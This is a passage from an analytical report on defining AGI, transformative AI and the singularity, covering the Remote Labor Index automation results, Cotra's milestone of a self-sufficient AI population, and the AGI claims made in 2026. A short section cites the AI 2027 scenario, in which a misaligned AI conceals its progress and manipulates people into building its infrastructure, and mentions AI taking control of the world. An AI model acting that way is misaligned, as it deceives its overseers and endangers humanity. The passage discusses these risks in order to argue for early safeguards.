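Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with work that people had already been paid to do. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources, discarded those that were incomplete or unsuitable, and kept 240 projects.

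Each project includes the instructions, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. The projects took people 29 hours and cost $633 on average, although half cost $200 or less. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe some of the public examples in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations. Another spent 30 hours arranging *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments.

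An AI agent receives the instructions and files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish.

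The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly all of the AI work was bad. Judges who rejected everything without looking would have agreed 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex. The judges spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, while a real client might find a fault weeks later, when a factory tried to make the product.

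In the first results, from October 2025, every system failed almost everything:

| System | Projects completed | Value of completed projects, out of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 (1.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 (0.9%) |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 (0.6%) |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 (0.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 (0.1%) |

Grok 4 did better than GPT-5 by number of projects but worse by value, so the ambiguity in "most" already affects results. The difference between the two systems is small, though, at about one project. The agents often submitted poor or incomplete work, and 17.6% of their submissions had faults such as corrupt or empty files. One common failure was a video lasting eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Most of the successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data collection.

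Mazeika and colleagues value each project at the price the human charged, so falling prices don't change the total value against which they measure AI. They track falling prices separately with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the lowest cost of completing all the projects acceptably. Suppose people charged $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and AI can do the first two for $10 each. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $720, so autoflation is 28%. AI can complete 67% of the projects, which account for 30% of the total value.

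The autoflation formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who tried the AI on the $700 project would pay for that attempt and then pay the human.

### A sixfold rise

The Center for AI Safety later published much higher scores in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The best score had risen about sixfold in roughly eight months. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* still has Fable 5 at the top and lists no result for GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may do better.

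Some of the rise probably came from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. These changes make the newer scores a fairer measure of what AI can do, but also make the rate of progress harder to judge.

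The quality still falls short on most projects. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the judges found a problem with how the prongs held the stone. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges passed 6.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to see that the bathroom picture is misleading, and AI judges are weak at that kind of computer use.

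Feasibility also requires an acceptable price. The test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each success would cost about $950, including failed attempts, which is more than the average human price of $633. Actual spending was presumably lower, and a sensible client would soon learn which projects to give it. But the client would also need time to check the work.

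### Why the index measures only feasibility

The freelancers had completed these projects and been paid before any AI attempted them. A score of 100% would therefore show that AI could have done the work, but not that clients had hired AI or that freelancers had lost customers.

Even as a measure of feasibility, it covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues used 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve a client or a team. Each agent gets one set of complete instructions, whereas real clients often work out what they want by rejecting early drafts. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on this and similar tests wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

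Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to generalise. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills that it could apply to new jobs too. Such an AI would be Nilsson's educable system, and it would matter much less that the jobs left to humans keep changing, because the AI could learn the new jobs as well. A system that scores 15.8% on the index is still far from doing all current remote work.

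OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients can therefore create paid work around AI even as AI gets better at the old work. An automation rate would not measure this new work, so research on adoption has to look at what clients buy.

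### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because she thinks it is too easy to water down. In January 2026 she proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that combines capability with deployment. Such a population would include AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human "suddenly dropped dead".

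To survive, the AI systems would need robots to repair power lines, cooling equipment and buildings. They could make their first extra copies by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware. With today's technology, that would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto them with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power plants.

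Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to replace materials that ran out and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also need to protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this would eventually take science far beyond what humans know. She doesn't require the AI systems to become more intelligent, although she thinks they would.

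This standard is much stricter than the Charter's "most" work. If the supply chain has 1,000 essential steps and AI can perform 999 of them, the population will die out unless it finds a way around the last one. Under the Charter's definition, AI can fail at some tasks and still qualify as AGI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar working definition of AGI in 2025. Cotra says that hers, unlike his, isn't "just a matter of pure capabilities". If AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still did the repairs and hardly any of the robots existed, it could already meet a pure capability definition but probably wouldn't meet Cotra's. After the last human died, the AI systems would have to build the robots before the power failed.

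Her milestone therefore requires both feasibility and adoption, but adoption is only needed in the industries that keep AI running. Schools, courts and hospitals could go on as before.

### Why dependence on deployment might be a strength

Morris and colleagues excluded deployment from their definition because it involves legal and social hurdles. Cotra calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, because this would make production faster and cheaper. In her view, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this by no more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. People who expect a much longer delay disagree with her about the future of AI, and she wants a forecast to show that disagreement.

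Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, would presumably doubt the estimate of a couple of years. Cotra would reply that the AI industry is keen on new technology, sells few products that regulators watch closely, and is already automating its own research. This is truer of software companies and chip designers than of mines and power grids, where a permit alone can take years. She adds that AI companies could take over slow parts of the chain themselves, and that earlier AI systems would already have automated much of it.

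However, forecasts are harder to interpret when the definition depends on deployment. If one person predicts self-sufficiency in 2033 and another in 2060, they may disagree about how quickly AI will improve, or only about how quickly companies will build robots. To show which, each forecaster would need to give two dates, one for the capability and one for the finished system.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not within ten, though she gives no precise percentages. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, our "silicon descendants" could probably keep living and evolving for centuries. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast absurd, which supports her view that you can no longer tell what people expect from their use of the word.

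### Changed lives and hidden self-sufficiency

AI could transform human life without being self-sufficient. Suppose AI does nearly all office work and scientific research, most adults work ten hours a week, and new medicines have doubled healthy lifespans. A few hundred thousand people still maintain power stations and mine quartz. If they all died, the AI systems would soon stop, so the world wouldn't meet Cotra's definition, though it would meet almost any definition based on change in the human environment. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical tasks.

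The milestone could also pass unnoticed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few jobs. Suppose a chip factory employs 40 technicians. They might be there out of habit, or they might fix one fault a year that would otherwise shut the factory down, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which. Companies could send the technicians home for six months and see what failed. But the trial would have to include the mines, the power grid and every supplier, and even if it succeeded, it wouldn't prove that the factory could run indefinitely.

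AI systems might also hide their progress. Cotra mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI with goals its makers didn't intend gets people to build the infrastructure it needs. The scenario is close to her main reason for choosing the milestone, because AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. She suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards running without people, and warns against waiting until they are obviously self-sufficient to add safeguards.

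## Hard cases for a definition by environmental change

A definition by environmental change can include something that clearly isn't AGI or a singularity if a large change in human life isn't sufficient for either, and it can exclude a clear example if such a change isn't necessary.

Whether a case counts depends on the version of each definition. This section defines capability by the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues, which requires the median performance of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It defines environmental change by the illustrative five-part rule, under which AI must cause at least six of eight indicators of living conditions to double or halve within 20 years, and the changes must last and apply to half of the world's population.

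### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the singularity has already happened. He says it was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He lists six things that people expect of a singularity and finds all of them in the long nineteenth century.

1. Technology grows exponentially, but nobody can predict it far ahead. The acceleration is clear over centuries, though it was hard to see at the time. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that Britain's efficiency in using labour and capital rose by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1830.
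2. Human life changes in a massive and disorienting way, including people's ecology, mentality and social organisation. This is Shalizi's best match. The economic historian Brad DeLong agrees with him in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). DeLong points out that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at its beginning, whereas farming, weaving and digging now occupy a small and shrinking share of people.
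3. The old limits of space and time disappear. News took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by steamship, but only minutes by telegraph after 1866.
4. People embrace a fusion with machines. This is the loosest match. Factory hands had to keep pace with their machines, but they went home without them.
5. Vast, inhuman systems process information and control people. Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains the idea in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). A carmaker doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, because the price of a battery sums up what thousands of strangers know about supplying one. No individual could hold all that knowledge.
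6. These systems have a relentless drive to expand. Shalizi chooses the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human, and he doesn't think they are intelligent in the way we are.

Only the second and third items describe people's surroundings, but they satisfy the oldest sense of "singularity", the one in Ulam's account. There was no AGI in 1918 by a capability definition. Someone who prefers an environmental definition has to accept Shalizi's conclusion, require that AI caused the change, or require faster change than occurred in the nineteenth century.

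If a definition by environmental change counts the Industrial Revolution as a singularity, it is reasonable to accept that result. Robin Hanson does so in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he calls the Industrial Revolution an event "worthy of the name", counts the start of farming as an earlier one, and expects another. Singularities then become recurring events. Accepting the same result does not work for AGI, because nobody wants a definition under which AGI already existed when the railways were built.

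If the definition requires AI to cause the change, the railways don't qualify, as long as "AI" doesn't include the market. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, DeLong (2025) describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems, but adds that they aren't artificial intelligences in the sense of neural networks. Farrell thinks that people who call markets artificial intelligences are wrong.

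Old machines are more of a problem than old institutions. Marc Weber, writing for the Computer History Museum in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (2021), quotes a definition by Kurzweil that covers any machine performing functions that require intelligence when people perform them. Basile Bouchon's loom of 1725, which read its patterns from punched paper tape, arguably qualifies, because it and its successors replaced the skills of master weavers. The rule therefore needs a narrower definition, such as computer systems that learn from data. Somebody then has to look inside the machine after all, though only to see what kind of machine it is. (Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity, would demand much more.)

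A speed requirement can be absolute or relative. Britain's Industrial Revolution was too slow for the 20-year rule, but it was fast relative to the economy before it. Hanson observes that each past transition took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The industrial transition took a few centuries, while the farming economy had doubled every 900 years. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a new transition would have to take well under 15 years to be as fast by this standard. The absolute limit seems better for most purposes, because how disruptive a fast change is depends on the length of a human career, and careers haven't shortened 60-fold as the doubling time has.

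Shalizi's conclusion about today is more modest than his headline. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) treats AI as another stage of a long industrial revolution, perhaps comparable in importance to markets and bureaucracies. This usefully corrects the idea that nothing like this has ever happened, but one past singularity is no evidence that the next would be smaller.

### Large effects from narrow systems

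Even if the definition requires AI to cause the change, that AI might be one that nobody would call general. In the earlier example, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, and the program they use might be able to do nothing else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends watching for dangerous abilities instead of for AGI, and gives sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as examples. A system might have one of these abilities and still be unable to do an ordinary task such as folding clothes.

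The virus program isn't AGI under a capability definition, and it probably isn't under the illustrative environmental rule either. That rule requires living space per person to double, and that space would rise by only about 11% if a tenth of the population died and the houses remained. Muehlhauser's historical chart similarly shows the Black Death as a far smaller change than the Industrial Revolution.

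The environmental definition may seem monstrous because it excludes so many deaths. A defender can reply that it measures how differently the survivors live, and that governments need a separate threshold for danger. But the survivors might close borders, abandon cities and move schools and offices online for good. Those changes could meet the definition, and a program that only designs viruses would then be AGI. The defender could avoid this by using the test to define a singularity rather than AGI. The pandemic is less of a problem for a capability definition, under which such a program is not AGI, however dangerous it is.

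The two definitions differ more clearly on mass automation without general ability. For example, 5,000 programs, each built for one occupation, might together take over most paid work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it plausible that separate AI services could collectively do most economically relevant tasks, and radically transform society, without any one system reaching human level. The researcher Eric Drexler calls such collections "comprehensive AI services", according to *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

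No single program in the collection comes close to AGI under a capability definition, although the collection could easily meet the environmental rule. Someone might object that a small extra program could send each request to the right specialist, making the collection look from outside like one very capable system. The best reply is to imagine a 5,001st occupation, which a general system could learn but the collection could not handle until engineers built another program.

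Weber suspects that people who lost their jobs to machines over the centuries cared little whether the machine was a loom or a neural network. He is probably right. But if those workers don't care whether the machine is general, "artificial general intelligence" is a poor name for what they do care about. "Singularity" fits better because Ulam's sense of the word doesn't require a particular kind of mind.

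### An expert in a vault

Suppose a company builds a system that matches the best human expert in every field, then locks it in a vault with no network connection. The system is AGI under a capability definition as soon as the engineers finish it, but not under an environmental definition, because it hasn't yet changed the human environment.

Morris and colleagues wrote their principle of judging a system by its potential rather than its deployment for situations like this. Some definitions of transformative AI use the same idea. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, cites a definition from the research organisation Epoch that covers AI that would cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "if deployed widely". The system in the vault meets that condition.

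But the "if" effectively turns the environmental definition into a capability definition that is unusually hard to test. Observers can no longer tell whether the machine qualifies by looking at the world. They have to predict what it would do outside the vault, and decide which world to imagine it in. Wide deployment under today's medical laws, with today's number of robots, would change much less than deployment in a country that had already rewritten its laws and built the robots.

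A defender of the definition could instead accept that the locked-up system doesn't count. This is sensible for "singularity", since life outside goes on as before, but much less so for "AGI", because the company could release the system or a thief could copy it at any time. A regulator who waited for changes in daily life would have no reason to inspect the building where the system is kept.

A legal ban is slightly different, because enforcing it would change people's surroundings. Governments might put inspectors in every large data centre and track every advanced chip. The machine could also have effects without doing any work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons changed the calculations behind conflicts between great powers, even though no country has used one in war since 1945. A banned AI that rivals knew about might similarly reshape alliances and military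 budgets. An environmental definition could count these effects only if its indicators covered military affairs, and the eight illustrative indicators don't.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates capability, deployment and societal transformation, and recommends basing each kind of policy on its own evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what systems can do, and help for workers can respond to job losses that economists observe. In the vault case, that means inspecting the building now and starting retraining programmes later.

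### Changes that no generation notices

Conservationists use the term "shifting baselines" for the way people judge nature by what they grew up with. In Weber's example, a young fisherwoman doesn't realise how small her catch is compared with past catches. He applies the idea to automation. Few people now remember the laundresses, telephone operators and bus conductors whose work machines took over, so most don't feel that anything is missing.

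AI could change working life in the same way. Suppose adults would average 24 hours of paid work a week without AI, and AI lowers that figure by 0.5% a year. The average would fall by less than three hours in each 25-year generation, and young people would regard the shorter week as normal. After about 140 years, the average would be 12 hours.

Under a capability definition, the result is the same whether or not anyone notices a change, since testers could compare the machines with skilled adults in any year. But the standard for "skilled" may also shift. If people stop learning to write computer programs because machines do it, the median human programmer gets worse, and the machines' percentile rank rises without any improvement in the machines. The best remedy is to keep records of human performance from a fixed year.

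The environmental rule fails here for two reasons. First, it requires fast change, and although the working week eventually halves, no 20-year period comes close to producing that gap. Second, statisticians may keep updating their estimate of life without AI using recent trends, which already include AI's effects. A fixed starting year solves the second problem, but estimates of a world without AI become more speculative as the decades pass.

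Whether to keep the speed requirement depends on the word being defined. "Singularity" suggests a point or a break, so a defender can reasonably say that 140 years of gentle change isn't one. The requirement is a mistake in a definition of transformation in general, because it would also rule out the Industrial Revolution. Speed is still worth measuring separately. Weber argues that people can keep moving into new kinds of work if young workers have time to train for them, but that a change fast enough to make masses of mid-career workers redundant could throw the economic system into chaos. A slow change might therefore alter human life just as deeply while hurting far fewer people.

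### One region transformed

The Industrial Revolution also shows how unevenly a change in the human environment can spread. DeLong wrote in 2013 that at least a quarter of the 7.2 billion people then alive led lives hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors. Only a tenth lived in countries with an average income above $20,000. If he was right, Shalizi's singularity was still incomplete almost a century after its supposed end.

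Suppose AI remakes life in one rich country with 1% of the world's people, and almost nothing changes elsewhere. The system is equally capable everywhere, so whether it counts as AGI under a capability definition doesn't depend on the country. Under the illustrative rule there is no AGI, because fewer than half of the world's people have been affected, but people in the transformed country would find that conclusion ridiculous.

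The best way to handle change that reaches some places before others is to name the population affected. Historians already do this when they say that Britain industrialised before Japan, and it makes sense in the same way to say that the singularity reached Korea before Peru. But it would be strange to say that AGI exists in Korea and not in Peru if both countries have access to the same model.

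A capability definition gives a single verdict, which would be little use to an official in Peru who wanted to know what to prepare for. She also couldn't assume that Peru would be unaffected by machines used abroad, because machines can change lives terribly in places where hardly anybody uses them. Weber notes that the cotton gin, by mechanising the cleaning of cotton, increased the demand for cotton and, with it, the sale of enslaved people.

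### Dividing the credit

Suppose economic growth doubles from 2% to 4% a year while AI, cheap energy and better institutions all spread. If a definition requires AI to have caused the change, nobody can tell whether it has been met until someone estimates how much of the extra growth came from AI. A capability definition avoids this problem because testers can examine the AI without knowing why the economy is growing.

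Crafts used growth accounting, a standard method in economics, to estimate how much steam contributed to Britain's growth. He first estimates the resources that better engines saved. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. With 9.659 million horsepower in use, the saving came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of Britain's output. Spread over 40 years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Crafts then adds the effect of having more engines per worker, and makes a similar estimate for railways.

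His results suggest that an important technology may not be obvious in the growth figures. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam contributed very little to growth before 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Steam's contribution peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Hanson similarly observes that no particular technology left much of a "fingerprint" on world economic growth from 1950 to 2003.

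Crafts also warns that growth accounting can't show how much faster the economy grew because of a technology. Without steam, for example, mill owners might have put their money into more water wheels. Estimating the technology's effect on growth requires a model of the world without it.

The task is even harder when technologies depend on each other. Leave institutions aside, and suppose economists somehow knew how fast the economy would grow in each of four situations:

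| | Expensive energy | Cheap energy |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| With AI | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Removing AI would lower growth from 4.0% to 2.3%, a loss of 1.7 points, and removing cheap energy would lower it by 1.8 points. These losses add up to 3.5 points, but the total increase is only 2 points, because most of the gain needs both and is counted twice. One way to avoid this is to average what AI adds without cheap energy (0.2 points) and with it (1.7 points). By this method, AI accounts for 0.95 points of the increase and energy for 1.05.

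The time it takes to reach a threshold depends on the method used to attribute growth to AI. Suppose the threshold is total output twice what it would have been without AI. The economy reaches it after about 42 years if 1.7 percentage points of annual growth are attributed to AI, and after about 75 years if 0.95 points are.

Several kinds of evidence would help fill in such a table. The best would come from places that have one ingredient without the other, such as a country that bans AI but has cheap energy. Simple comparisons could mislead, because rich and well-run countries may adopt everything early. Introducing AI to regions at different times would give more convincing evidence, especially if a lottery decided the order. If AI caused the growth, it should also begin in the industries that use the most AI, and only after they start using it. In 1870, almost half of Britain's steam power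 was in mining and cotton textiles, and farms had hardly any, so steam engines on farms can't explain much of the change in farming by then. Finally, researchers would need to trace where the cheap energy came from, because if AI designed the new power stations, some of the growth attributed to energy should be attributed to AI.

If the evidence remains unclear, defenders of the definition can best reply that important changes rarely have one cause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever transformed society on the largest scale alone, and they suggest that AI may be a cluster of technologies. A rule can therefore reasonably depend on whether the change would have happened without AI, as long as nobody treats the answer as a measure of how much of the change AI caused by itself.

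### What survives

With these repairs, the definition becomes:

AI has transformed the human environment of a named population if two conditions hold. First, at least six of eight agreed indicators are at least double, or at most half, what they would have been if, after a fixed year, nobody anywhere had used computer systems that learn from data. Second, no government could practically reverse the change. The transformation is a singularity if it took less than 20 years.

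A definition by environmental change excludes steam engines and any pandemic whose survivors return to their old way of life. It includes narrow programs that take over most work, which is acceptable because meeting the definition no longer implies that any machine is general. Gradual change counts as a transformation but not as a singularity, and one country can be transformed before another.

No amendment can fix the vault case without making the definition depend on what a machine could do. It is therefore better to use "AGI" for a capability and keep the amended definition for transformation and the singularity.

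The original proposal, that AI has changed human life by more than a set amount, fits in one sentence and seems easy for a non-expert to judge. The amended one can't be applied until somebody chooses a population, a starting year, eight indicators and a model of a world without AI. It also no longer gives a single date for the transformation, which might come in 2045 for South Korea and in 2070 for Bolivia. If economists later improved their model, either date could move ten years earlier.

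## Whether AGI has arrived, and when it will, under each definition

By early December 2026, AI had met the loosest definitions of AGI and was far from meeting the strictest. People could still reasonably disagree about whether it had met a few of the definitions in between. The amended environmental definition is hard to apply precisely, but most living conditions have clearly neither doubled nor halved.

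### What Brockman and Huang claimed

When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Live Science, he predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard.

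In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that Brockman was making a historical claim about an era, not reporting a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, yet it began the smartphone era. People can check such a claim only later, from what follows. Brockman may turn out to be right if Astra's successors change how people live, even if Astra itself fell short of AGI. If progress stalls, people will probably forget the AGI era, however well Astra scored. His claim is therefore partly a forecast, and a puzzle score is only indirect evidence for it.

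He was blunter in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He is making a claim about the present, so it is fair to ask what evidence would support it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media four days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he had a commercial interest in the claim. Business Standard reported that he had already said in March, before Astra launched, that AGI had effectively arrived. The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

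Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang, arguing that declaring AGI without first explaining the term muddies the debate, according to Expansión. He also thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, because it has made large advances in areas such as programming but hasn't shown the same strength in general.

Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it. Rebecca Johnson objected to OpenAI's Charter definition because what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Two societies could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is AGI.

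Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI, so her argument better supports withholding judgment than concluding that it isn't.

### A proof and a singularity in November

The most striking new evidence came from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified, meaning a computer checked every step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

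Elon Musk responded on November 22 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed people to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

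They were using different standards. Alpöge and Claude's proof is strong evidence of superhuman ability in part of mathematics, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. But Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and Chollet's depends on how much practice a system needs, which was the point of LeCun's comparison with teenagers. Neither man was discussing the singularity in Ulam's sense, which involves a change in how people live, and a proof can transform number theory in a week without changing life outside the field.

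VentureBeat's Carl Franzen takes a middle position. He thinks a threshold has clearly been crossed, but that this is not yet a "post-human Singularity" because people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

Unlike Brockman, Huang and Musk, Ethan Mollick chose a definition before judging whether AGI had arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he counts a system as AGI if it can match most human experts at nearly any kind of thinking work that people do on a computer. He admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, which involve more than a computer.

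Mollick then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of difficult tasks. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for doing so. It read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 city and county governments for that service.

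Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His verdict is more informative than the others because readers know what it means. But he chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and writing a promising plan is much easier than making $20,000 a year.

### Growth, jobs and adoption

In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

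An annual rate is the growth that would result if the same pace lasted all year. The economy grew by 1.1% during the quarter itself (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). The bureau raised its first estimate of the annual rate from 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices, and will publish another estimate on December 23. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annual rates of 0.1%, 4% and 0.2% in three of the four quarters of 2025.

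Full-year figures are a better guide. In its October forecast, the International Monetary Fund projects 2026 growth of 2.3% in the United States, 1.1% in the euro area and 1.3% in Britain, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). It projects that world growth will fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026. All of these rates are well below Satya Nadella's 10%.

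AI is already affecting these numbers, mainly through investment. The IMF thinks that strong spending on AI has offset the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. This growth comes from building AI rather than using it, and Nadella said such supply-side growth wasn't enough. The war had much larger effects in some places. The IMF expects the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by about 16% each. These contractions would count toward a definition of AGI based on any large change in living conditions, regardless of cause.

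American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with mass automation, but it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect on jobs. Unemployment fell partly because the workforce shrank. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left the workforce in November and that employers cut 6,000 jobs. Many older workers are retiring, and the government has restricted immigration. The AI investment boom also increased hiring in factories and construction.

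Young people have had a harder time. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. A gap between exposed jobs and others is better evidence about AI than the overall unemployment rate, since a weak economy would normally hurt both groups. But it may not hurt them equally, so other causes remain possible.

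Estimates of how many firms use AI vary enormously:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, September 21 to October 4, 2026 | US businesses that report using AI | 24.6% |
| The same survey, averaged over six rounds | US businesses with at least 250 employees that report using AI | 40.7% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, September 2026 | Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
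| Survey of nearly 6,000 executives, published in February 2026 | Firms in four rich countries that actively use AI | 69% |

The first figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which gives 17.3% for November 2025, so adoption rose by about two-fifths in less than a year. The second is from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and the third is from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Willison also shows that in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. Reported use was much higher under the new question, so a definition of AGI based on this survey would have come closer to being met because the wording changed.

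*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years. The survey predates Astra, so current effects may be larger. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37% of respondents reported some effect from AI on their company's earnings, the same share as a year earlier.

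AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, but that figure is less certain because it came from unnamed sources. Together these would be less than half of one percent of the American economy, which is worth more than $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, but most executives haven't yet noticed such gains at their firms.

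### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the evidence available in early December 2026. The last column shows how confident an observer can be in each verdict.

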